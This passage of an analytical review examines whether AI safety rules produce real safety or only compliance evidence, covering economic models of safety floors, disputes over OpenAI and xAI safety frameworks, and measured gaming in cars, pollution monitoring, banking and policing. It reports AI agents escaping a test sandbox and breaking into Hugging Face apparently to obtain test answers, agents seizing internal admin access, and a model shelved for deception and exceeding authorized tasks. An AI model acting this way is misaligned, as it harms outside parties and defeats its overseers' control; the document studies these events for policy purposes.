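| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the upstream firm still earns more by contributing to safety as before. If the floor is just above 0.375, the upstream firm stops contributing, and final safety drops by a quarter. For floors between 0.375 and 0.5, final safety equals the floor and is lower than with no rule. Laufer's article calls a floor "weak" if it is at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway.

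Floors above 0.5 increase safety even when they apply only to the downstream firm, though that firm pays for much of the increase. At a floor of 1, the upstream firm contributes just enough to keep the downstream firm from withdrawing and takes all the profit. If the floor is above 2, the firms abandon the product.

Renegotiating the revenue split does not prevent the damage. In the paper's worked example, the floor is 0.49 and the firms choose the split that maximizes their joint payoff. The upstream firm then takes almost 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245 to safety, but the final level is still only 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games over a grid of floors and revenue splits and found harmful floors under each of three standard bargaining rules.

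Their general result is that some floor slightly below the unregulated safety level will backfire whenever both firms share the revenue and both would do some work on safety and performance without a rule. This covers many cases, but the range of harmful floors can be narrow. The range shrinks as the downstream firm's share of revenue grows, because the upstream firm would then do less safety work without a floor and so has less to cut. In the example, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire if the upstream firm receives half of the revenue, but only those between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire if it receives a fifth.

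### Floors for both firms

With floors of 0.5 for the upstream firm and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would without regulation. The firms would choose these same levels if they could act as one company.

The firms cannot reach this outcome through a promise, because the downstream firm moves last. Once the upstream firm has contributed 0.5, the downstream firm earns 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25, but only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised. The upstream firm foresees this and contributes less too. The floors act as a commitment device that lets each firm rely on the other's contribution.

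In the three-field illustration, adding an upstream floor of 0.8 to the downstream floor of 1.2 raises final safety without reducing performance. Performance can also improve when work on safety makes work on performance cheaper. Laufer and colleagues prove that floors slightly above the level each firm would choose anyway benefit both firms, provided that safety and performance neither compete nor help each other too strongly. They suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation. A company might also favor a rule because it burdens a rival.

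Both floors need to be high enough. If the regulator in the simple example sets floors of 0.1 upstream and 0.45 downstream, the upstream firm cuts its contribution to 0.1 and final safety falls to 0.45. A floor for the upstream firm alone never lowers final safety in this model, because the downstream firm keeps adding 0.25 to whatever it receives.

### When safety raises the price of access

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar chain and finds no backfiring. One provider supplies a general model to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety, each firm negotiates a fee for access, and the firms then decide how much safety work to add and how much to sell. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. The provider still gains from safety because a safer model is worth more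 to the firms, so the provider can charge them more.

Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data devoted to it. Suppose accident costs make each firm want the equivalent of 100 units. If the provider supplies 40, each firm adds 60, and if the provider supplies only 20, each adds 80. Because the firms fill any gap without being required to, a downstream floor of 90 gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm fills the gap only if a floor requires it to. The timing of payment negotiations also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, so leaving more work to its customers lowers what they will pay, whereas the firms in Laufer and colleagues' model settle the split beforehand.

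| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream response if the upstream firm does less and there is no rule | Adds the same amount as before | Fills the gap |
| Downstream floor below the unregulated level | Can reduce final safety | Changes nothing |
| Upstream floor above what the upstream firm already does | Raises final safety | Raises final safety only once it exceeds what downstream firms would reach themselves |

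The last row matters for audits. If an audit forces the provider in the example to supply 70 units instead of 40, each firm cuts its own work from 60 to 30 and final safety stays at 100. The requirement may still be worthwhile, because the provider does once the work that every firm would otherwise repeat. But a regulator that recorded only the provider's improvement would overstate the gain in safety.

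Competition leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. But it also reduces each firm's profits, which lowers the return on safety work. The provider's return rises with the number of customers, because the same safety training benefits all of them. Adding competitors can therefore lower final safety in a market with few firms and raise it in a market with many.

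The provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the value that it creates. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy considers other ways to increase safety investment:

- Higher fines for accidents increase it, as long as safety work can prevent most of the added cost. They also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.
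- Subsidies increase it without reducing profits, but the regulator has to fund them. If the firms do some safety work themselves, a subsidy to the firms raises final safety, while a small one to the provider mainly shifts work upstream. If the firms do none, the subsidy should go to the provider.
- A floor above the market level increases it, but if the floor is too strict, firms may refuse to use the model or the provider may leave the market.

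Which model fits better probably depends on the customer. A hospital chain that negotiates its own contract and has its own safety staff resembles Tsoy's firms. A small software company that accepts standard terms and runs a fixed set of checks is more like the downstream firm in Laufer and colleagues' model.

### Where the models may not hold

In both models, the regulator can measure safety, and firms meet the floor or leave the market. Tsoy explicitly assumes perfect enforcement, with audits and fines large enough to secure it. If the regulator saw only a compliance score, a downstream firm could make up a shortfall below the floor by putting effort into compliance evidence instead of safety. If customers also judged the product by that score, the upstream firm could cut its real safety work without losing revenue. Even a floor well above the unregulated level might then reduce safety,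 a danger neither model includes.

A weak standard can also backfire only if customers pay for safety. If customers in the simple example paid a tenth as much for each unit of safety, the firms would reach only 0.05 without regulation, and only floors between 0.0375 and 0.05 would do damage. Customers have reason to pay for accurate medical summaries, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers. Backfiring is therefore a smaller concern for catastrophic risk than for everyday faults. The firms in Laufer and colleagues' model value safety only for the revenue it brings, so the floors that suit both firms best may also be too low for the public. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

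The models also have few players. Laufer and colleagues prove their general results for one firm at each stage and leave competition to later work. Tsoy adds competing downstream firms but makes them identical, and keeps one provider in the main analysis. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm can only add safety, although they note research showing that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. If that happens often, a downstream rule might have benefits that their analysis leaves out.

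The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois place their duties on upstream developers, so they do not match the case that backfires. The warning is more relevant to rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or hiring, when the underlying model's developer has no matching duty. Laufer points to the EU's AI Act, which sets different requirements for model providers and for companies that build applications, and urges regulators to consider how a requirement on one group will affect the other.

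Both papers are theoretical, and neither identifies a company that cut its safety work because its customers faced a rule. Laufer's article makes clear that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. Testing the prediction would require knowing how much an upstream developer spent on safety before and after a rule took effect for its customers, and how much of that spending reduced harm.

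## What evidence is there of the gap among AI developers?

The evidence on AI developers comes from disputes over published promises, studies of what companies disclose, and one large accident. It covers statements that may be false, accurate results that reveal little, and harm that no rule covered. Very little of it shows motive, because careless drafting, immature tests and haste can produce the same evidence as a decision to spend less on safety.

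### Promises that may not match conduct

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. It was the first model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, soon alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the framework requires for that rating. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a failure would be illegal. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the statute.

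The dispute was about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers models with High cybersecurity capability. In the safeguards column, OpenAI calls for protection against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", and sets no further condition. This safeguard therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model more than its sale to customers. In the risk column, however, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The question was whether every High-rated model needed the safeguard or only one that could also act alone for long periods.

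OpenAI took the narrower reading. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, it called the existing wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

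The wording favors the Midas Project's reading, though not decisively. A list of safeguards with no stated condition normally applies unconditionally. But the framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High capability in any tracked category. That entry would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself to require those safeguards.

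The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because under either one OpenAI would have wanted good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments that could show protection against a misaligned model. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxies. It also reports there that a US government testing center saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks through tens of hours of analysis. Government experts were using the model at the time, so this doesn't prove that it could work without direction, but it makes OpenAI's conclusion less secure.

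The episode is mixed evidence of OpenAI's motive. The company published most of the facts that its critics used, including an admission that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for a full safeguards report, which is hard to reconcile with concealment. But it also wrote the rule, interpreted it, and announced the interpretation in the same document as the release. A stricter reading would have required work it had not done. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or regulator has publicly settled which reading is right.

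The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. It concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet the new law. The framework lists risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September.

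OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The older framework has no loss-of-control category, but it lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as areas for research.

Nothing public shows whether OpenAI's staff assigned the tiers privately. If they did, the company withheld evidence that outsiders had been led to expect. If not, it wrote regulators a framework describing a process it was not running, which would be close to pure evidence effort. Either way, a regulator who read only the May document would have been misled about how OpenAI assessed its models that summer.

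xAI, the developer of the Grok models, supplied an earlier case with a number in it. As Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so no law bound xAI to its promise. An exception that surfaces a week after the rule invites more suspicion than a badly worded table, but it is still possible that the drafters only ever had chatbots in mind.

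Outsiders could spot xAI's exception because the promise contained a number. A company can avoid such embarrassment by writing vaguer promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but urges it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also asks Anthropic to reverse what it calls the third version's "walk-back" of commitments to pause development. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the revision, but promising less also lowers a developer's legal risk, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

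### Accurate results that reveal little

The best quantitative study of selective reporting concerns capability, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analyzed about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking that companies use in their marketing.

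"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Such selection can inflate the published score considerably. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve. The highest score will then be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true level. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the published score will be about 20 points too high, even though the company reported it accurately.

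Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the site. Increasing the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data the site's users generated, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies that benefited, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The study shows that companies select favorable results when the rules allow it and sales depend on the score. It doesn't show that anyone set out to deceive. Developers routinely build many versions of a model, and the site permitted private testing. A developer could select safety test results in the same way if it could run the test repeatedly and report one result.

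Safety benchmarks have had a different weakness, in that scores could improve without any dedicated safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of language models on common safety tests and a combined measure of general ability. Many safety scores rose almost automatically as models became more capable. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The models in that study are long obsolete and its correlations may not hold for current ones, so the study is best read as the start of a line of work.

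Researchers responded to *Safetywashing* by building tests that separate the two. MASK, which Ren and other colleagues published in 2025, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, so knowing more facts doesn't raise a model's score. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. What followed is a little discouraging, because xAI adopted this more informative test as a condition of release in its framework and then released a model that failed it.

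In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on topics such as outside testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero in that area.

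A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found bad security. A company might protect its weights well but not say how, because the details could help thieves. The rubric measures compliance evidence, and the researchers called for disclosures that others can verify. OpenAI received the highest score, but its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. One incident can't refute a ranking of sixteen companies, but it is a reason not to read OpenAI's 83% as a measure of safety.

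The *AI Safety Index* extends this work to a wider set of questions, including how well companies test for dangerous abilities. The 2026 edition praises OpenAI's external testing and calls its risk assessment comparatively broad. Assessing the quality of testing makes the index more informative than a count of disclosures, because a good test can lead a company to fix a problem. But the index doesn't estimate how much harm companies' practices prevent.

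### A disputed yardstick for capability

In late November 2026, AI companies began arguing over a measure that does not yet carry consequences. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposed measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

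If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that a model may not go below without further safeguards. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it has tracked the general progress of language models for years.

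Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

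Kaplan's last objection is another form of the multitask problem, because a limit on one measured route to capability makes the unmeasured routes more attractive. The limit would also reverse the direction of cheating, since a developer wants its best version to count on a leaderboard but would want regulators to measure a version that predicts text badly.

The two companies are rivals, so each has reasons to prefer a measure that suits its own methods. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, which makes plain obstruction a less likely explanation. Economic theory gives good grounds to predict that companies would game a perplexity limit, but there is no data yet because no developer has worked under one.

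### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents built on two of its models. Agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps. They escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

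The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. The statute's definitions suggest why. The reported damage fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident if it injures someone, and nobody reported an injury. The duty to report a model that deceives its developer comes closer to applying, but it is debatable whether a test of hacking ability falls within the exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

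This incident is the clearest case so far of harm that a rule did not cover. The gap in the statute is not evidence about OpenAI's motives, and the company disclosed the incident although SB 53 did not require it to. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, so the problem was not limited to one developer.

The allegations about the care OpenAI took beforehand do concern hidden action. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that agents had escaped. The difference matters a lot for judging motive, because staff who ignore a warning have made a choice, while staff who miss one may have had too much data to read.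 The economic model treats the two more alike, because a company that doesn't bear the full cost of accidents will also hire too few people to read the data.

State officials moved quickly. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asking it to stop such evaluations until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama opened its own investigation (Priest, 2026) and subpoenaed OpenAI (Gold, 2026). California issued a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

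On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim in California can rest on breaches of other statutes. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, which could cost it far more than a fine under SB 53.

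The complaint also says the state could learn little about incidents after they happened. OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint alleges that the company refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. These are one side's claims at the start of a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a challenge every major developer has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and worked constructively with the Attorney General.

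### The amendments OpenAI requested

On 21 August, after the letter from the attorneys general and before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, The Next Web reports, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

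The proposal closely fits the July incident and may be too narrow as a result. The definition of a serious incident would cover an agent breaking into Hugging Face, but apparently not one taking over only OpenAI's own systems, unless it also threatened someone else's data. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. The request for stronger internal security would create a duty to prevent such an event, but not to watch for it. With the legislative session almost over, Politico found it unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

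OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it, so its later request for stricter rules drew attention. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties would cost smaller developers more and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI's request is weak evidence of concern for safety, because a company that cared only about its market share might make the same request.

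### When developers acted on their own findings

Some evidence counts against the gap. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

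A delay is better evidence of real effort than a document, because it loses the company sales in a fast-moving market and is hard to fake. The tests were also OpenAI's own, and no American statute required the model to pass them. A company that treated alignment tests only as material for reports would have had little reason to act on a bad result.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes a two-week pause in some frontier training after the July intrusion, which the company used to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in OpenAI's framework, and reports that the company strengthened its protections before release. Even the contested system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes results that a company intent on looking safe would have left out. Outside testers found six methods that defeated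 one of the model's main safeguards in every example they tried, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that these findings didn't require delaying the release and said it would fix the gaps.

How much this evidence shows depends on why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. After July, the company faced investigations in several states, and some of its customers had read about the intrusion. Public scrutiny makes another accident more damaging to a developer, so the developer takes more care even without a rule. A developer that cares about the public would be expected to shelve the model, but so would one that could not risk a second scandal. The public gains from the delay either way, but if the company was mainly avoiding scandal, its extra care may fade when attention moves elsewhere.

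OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development of any model with Critical cybersecurity capability until the company has specified safeguards to match. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), published four days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Calvin argued that the unreleased model involved already appeared to meet that threshold. If Calvin was right, the pause was less voluntary than it looks, because OpenAI was partly acting late on a promise it had already made.

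### Has anyone measured both?

No published study appears to have measured both compliance evidence and real harm reduction for the same AI developers. The White House scorecard and the *AI Safety Index* grade disclosures and practices but do not measure harm. *The Leaderboard Illusion* measures distortion in a capability score. The intrusion is an actual harm, but it is only one event, and the companies that disclosed similar escapes did not report them in a common format.

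To judge safety from the figure of 80 losses of control, a researcher would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was, and how many similar incidents other developers had. Even then the comparison could mislead, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that barely monitors them. If the first company detects 80 of 100 escapes and a careless rival detects 20 of 200, the rival will report a quarter as many incidents despite having twice as many.

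A sound study would therefore need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on how closely the developer looks for it, such as reports from victims or the same tests run by an outsider on every company's systems. It would also need enough companies, or enough years, to separate the effect of better compliance from luck. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

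## What happened in industries where the gap could be measured?

In several older industries, researchers have measured the gap between what the regulator saw and what actually happened, which nobody has yet done for AI developers. They used records of the real outcome that the regulated party did not control, such as fuel receipts, loan defaults or satellite readings. These cases provide a good deal of evidence about what makes a gap grow or disappear, but little about how common such gaps are, because economists tend to look where they already suspect gaming.

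### Tests that the regulated party could predict

The European Union announced its first binding limit on carbon dioxide from cars in 2007 and began enforcing it in 2012. The limit applied to the average emissions of all the new cars a company sold. No carmaker met it in 2007, and leaving the cars unchanged would have meant an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. Compliance depended on a laboratory test in which a driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill. Carmakers funded the facilities that ran the test. They could also remove the car's side mirrors, tape over its seams, overinflate its tires, or tune its engine to the test's exact speeds.

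A car's carbon emissions depend directly on the fuel it burns, so fuel receipts can reveal a misleading official rating. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used records from a Dutch fuel card company covering 24 million refuellings by 266,000 drivers. Each record gives the fuel bought and the distance driven since the last stop. Cars released in 1998 used about 12% more fuel on the road than their official ratings indicated, and the gap grew to almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in the ratings after the policy began was false.

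All carmakers faced the limit at once, so there was no unregulated group to compare them with. The case that the policy caused the gap therefore rests mainly on timing, but the timing is persuasive. The gap was fairly stable before 2007 and then rose for every large brand. After Reynaert and Sallee allowed for changes in driving conditions, car models and the age of the cars, the increase was still at least 34 percentage points. A study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2019) found a similar but smaller rise, from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017, in data on 1.3 million vehicles from eight countries. The campaign group Transport & Environment attributes 24 points of the gap in 2014 to carmakers exploiting loose test rules, up from 5 points in 2002.

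Gaming let carmakers meet the limit without expensive changes, which kept prices down, but buyers paid for more fuel than the label promised. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained much more from the lower prices than they lost from the misleading labels. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions, and at $40 per ton of carbon it came to $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014.

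The test rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from modifying the test car, for example by taping its seams. The result was accurate for the taped car but was a poor guide to the cars on sale. Volkswagen went further and committed fraud. It fitted diesel cars with software, known as a defeat device, that recognized the laboratory test and fully ran the nitrogen oxide controls only during the test, so the evidence it produced was false. The scheme became public in 2015, after researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Both methods worked because the carmaker knew exactly what the test would look like.

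The EU introduced a new emissions test in September 2017. A later study by the same council, using fuel records from more than 160,000 cars, found a 14% gap between official and real-world emissions, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Its co-author Jan Dornoff warned that the official figures would become less and less representative unless regulators acted. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) draws on readings from fuel meters built into about 8 million cars, so European regulators no longer have to rely on fuel cards and volunteers to learn what cars emit.

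Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a cleaner experiment because many sites were tested only on scheduled days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether each county meets federal limits on airborne particles. Measuring daily costs about twice as much as measuring every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to track pollution around 1,193 of these sites on all six days of the cycle.

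Around monitors that ran every sixth day, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the level had been far below the limit. Pollution around monitors that ran every day did not vary with the six-day schedule. When a sixth-day monitor was permanently shut down, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the dates it used to measure. This pattern is hard to explain without deliberate avoidance of monitoring.

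Local governments seem to have played a part. They run the monitors and face penalties if their county fails. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which urge people to drive less, on monitored days. The cost of responding also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which use only about 60% of their capacity and can easily move production to another day. Moving production would cost much more for a coal power plant that runs around the clock.

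Zou found almost no gap at sites that measured every third day, which suggests that doubling the frequency would remove most of the problem. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that, from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher when third-day sites were offline and 4% higher when daily sites were. Its result for sixth-day sites was inconclusive. A daily site goes offline only when something interrupts it, and the inspector general warned that agencies could be switching monitors off when they expect bad air. However, the evaluation used estimates that blend satellite data with readings from the monitors, so the estimates might shift when a monitor stops reporting. Zou used nearly raw satellite data to avoid this kind of problem, so Zou's estimate of the gap's size is more convincing. The EPA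 accepted the inspector general's advice to restrict access to the schedule and to screen sites regularly against other pollution data.

### Estimates that banks made themselves

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors or the state. Until 2007 the required share was the same for most loans to companies. An international agreement called Basel II then let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital required, which saved the bank money. The supervisor had to approve each model, and the bank had to check it every year against actual defaults.

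German supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, took advantage of the delay. For several years, one bank's capital could depend on its estimate for a company while another bank's capital did not depend on its own estimate for the same company. Both were predicting the same event, so their estimates should have been about equal. In simplified form, the comparison is

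ln(estimated chance of default) = F + B + δM

F and B capture everything about the company and the bank, respectively, in that year. M is 1 if the estimate affects the bank's capital and 0 otherwise, and δ is the effect of the rule. Behn and colleagues used data from 2008 to 2012 on the 45 German banks that adopted the models, and found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital depended on them.

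Loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's risk estimate were no safer than other loans. Banks reported an average default risk of 1.8% for these loans, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted each year. For the other loans, they reported 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If actual defaults had determined capital requirements, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

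Banks underreported risk most where they had the most to gain. Underreporting was greater at banks short of capital, and for borrowers with low estimated risk, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. It was also greater under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Behn and colleagues found a smaller effect for the very few companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

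The models underestimated risk by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. This did not require anyone to falsify a number, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules took effect. Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, since the rule changed how banks used their models and so made the models less accurate. The approved models ranked borrowers by risk better than the other models did, but they underestimated the level of risk, which determined how much capital banks had to hold.

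The underestimation appeared in every year of the study despite yearly checks, which is the most worrying finding for other regulators. One reason may be that each check covered too few defaults. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1.8% chance of default and the true chance is 2.5%. The supervisor expects 18 defaults and sees about 25, but such a count often varies by four or more by chance, so the supervisor cannot be sure that the model is wrong. The same difference would be unmistakable across the roughly 50,000 loans that Behn and colleagues could study together. Many banks also had more than 100 models, which made the pattern even harder for a supervisor to see.

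### When investigators and examiners arrive

Cars, air monitors and bank models all produce numbers that someone can distort. Scrutiny can also change how much of the underlying work people do, and American policing is a disturbing example. In a "pattern-or-practice" investigation, the federal or a state government examines whether a police department routinely violates people's rights. In a 2020 paper, Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied what happened to crime after these investigations. Marginal Revolution's *Policing the Police* (2020) reports their findings.

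Most investigations seem to have helped. Homicides and total crime fell on average when an investigation did not follow a viral incident of deadly force. But every investigation that did follow one led to a large increase in both, and Devi and Fryer estimate that these investigations caused almost 900 extra homicides and almost 34,000 extra felonies. According to the Manhattan Institute's account of an interview with Fryer, the survey covered more than two dozen investigations, and the viral cases included Ferguson and Chicago.

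Devi and Fryer's leading explanation, quoted in Mother Jones' *Here's How Police React to Being Investigated*, is that officers sharply reduced their activity. They found this drop in every city for which they had data, and the other explanations they considered fit the data less well, though the data were incomplete. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because there are few viral cases, but the explanation fits the model of an agent with several tasks. An officer who stops nobody avoids making a stop that ends up on the news, and nobody traces the crimes that a stop would have prevented back to that officer.

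The parallel with AI is imperfect because a developer that does less may also release less, which can make the public safer. The danger is that a company under investigation after a scandal might test its models less aggressively or search its logs less closely, and so uncover fewer problems and have fewer incidents to report.

Fair lending is a more encouraging example of scrutiny. US law has prohibited discrimination in credit since the 1970s, and examiners visit lenders routinely, whether or not they suspect a violation. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders check their models. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated team for preventing discrimination. Lenders typically screened each model for risk and did the most thorough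 tests on those that set prices or decided who got a loan. If approval rates differed too much between groups, many looked for another model that performed about as well with a smaller difference. Firms not covered by these laws do not reliably take any of these steps.

The interviewees gave most of the credit to examinations. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than avoiding lawsuits. An examiner can ask for a lender's tests before anyone complains, while a lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the harm and can prove it.

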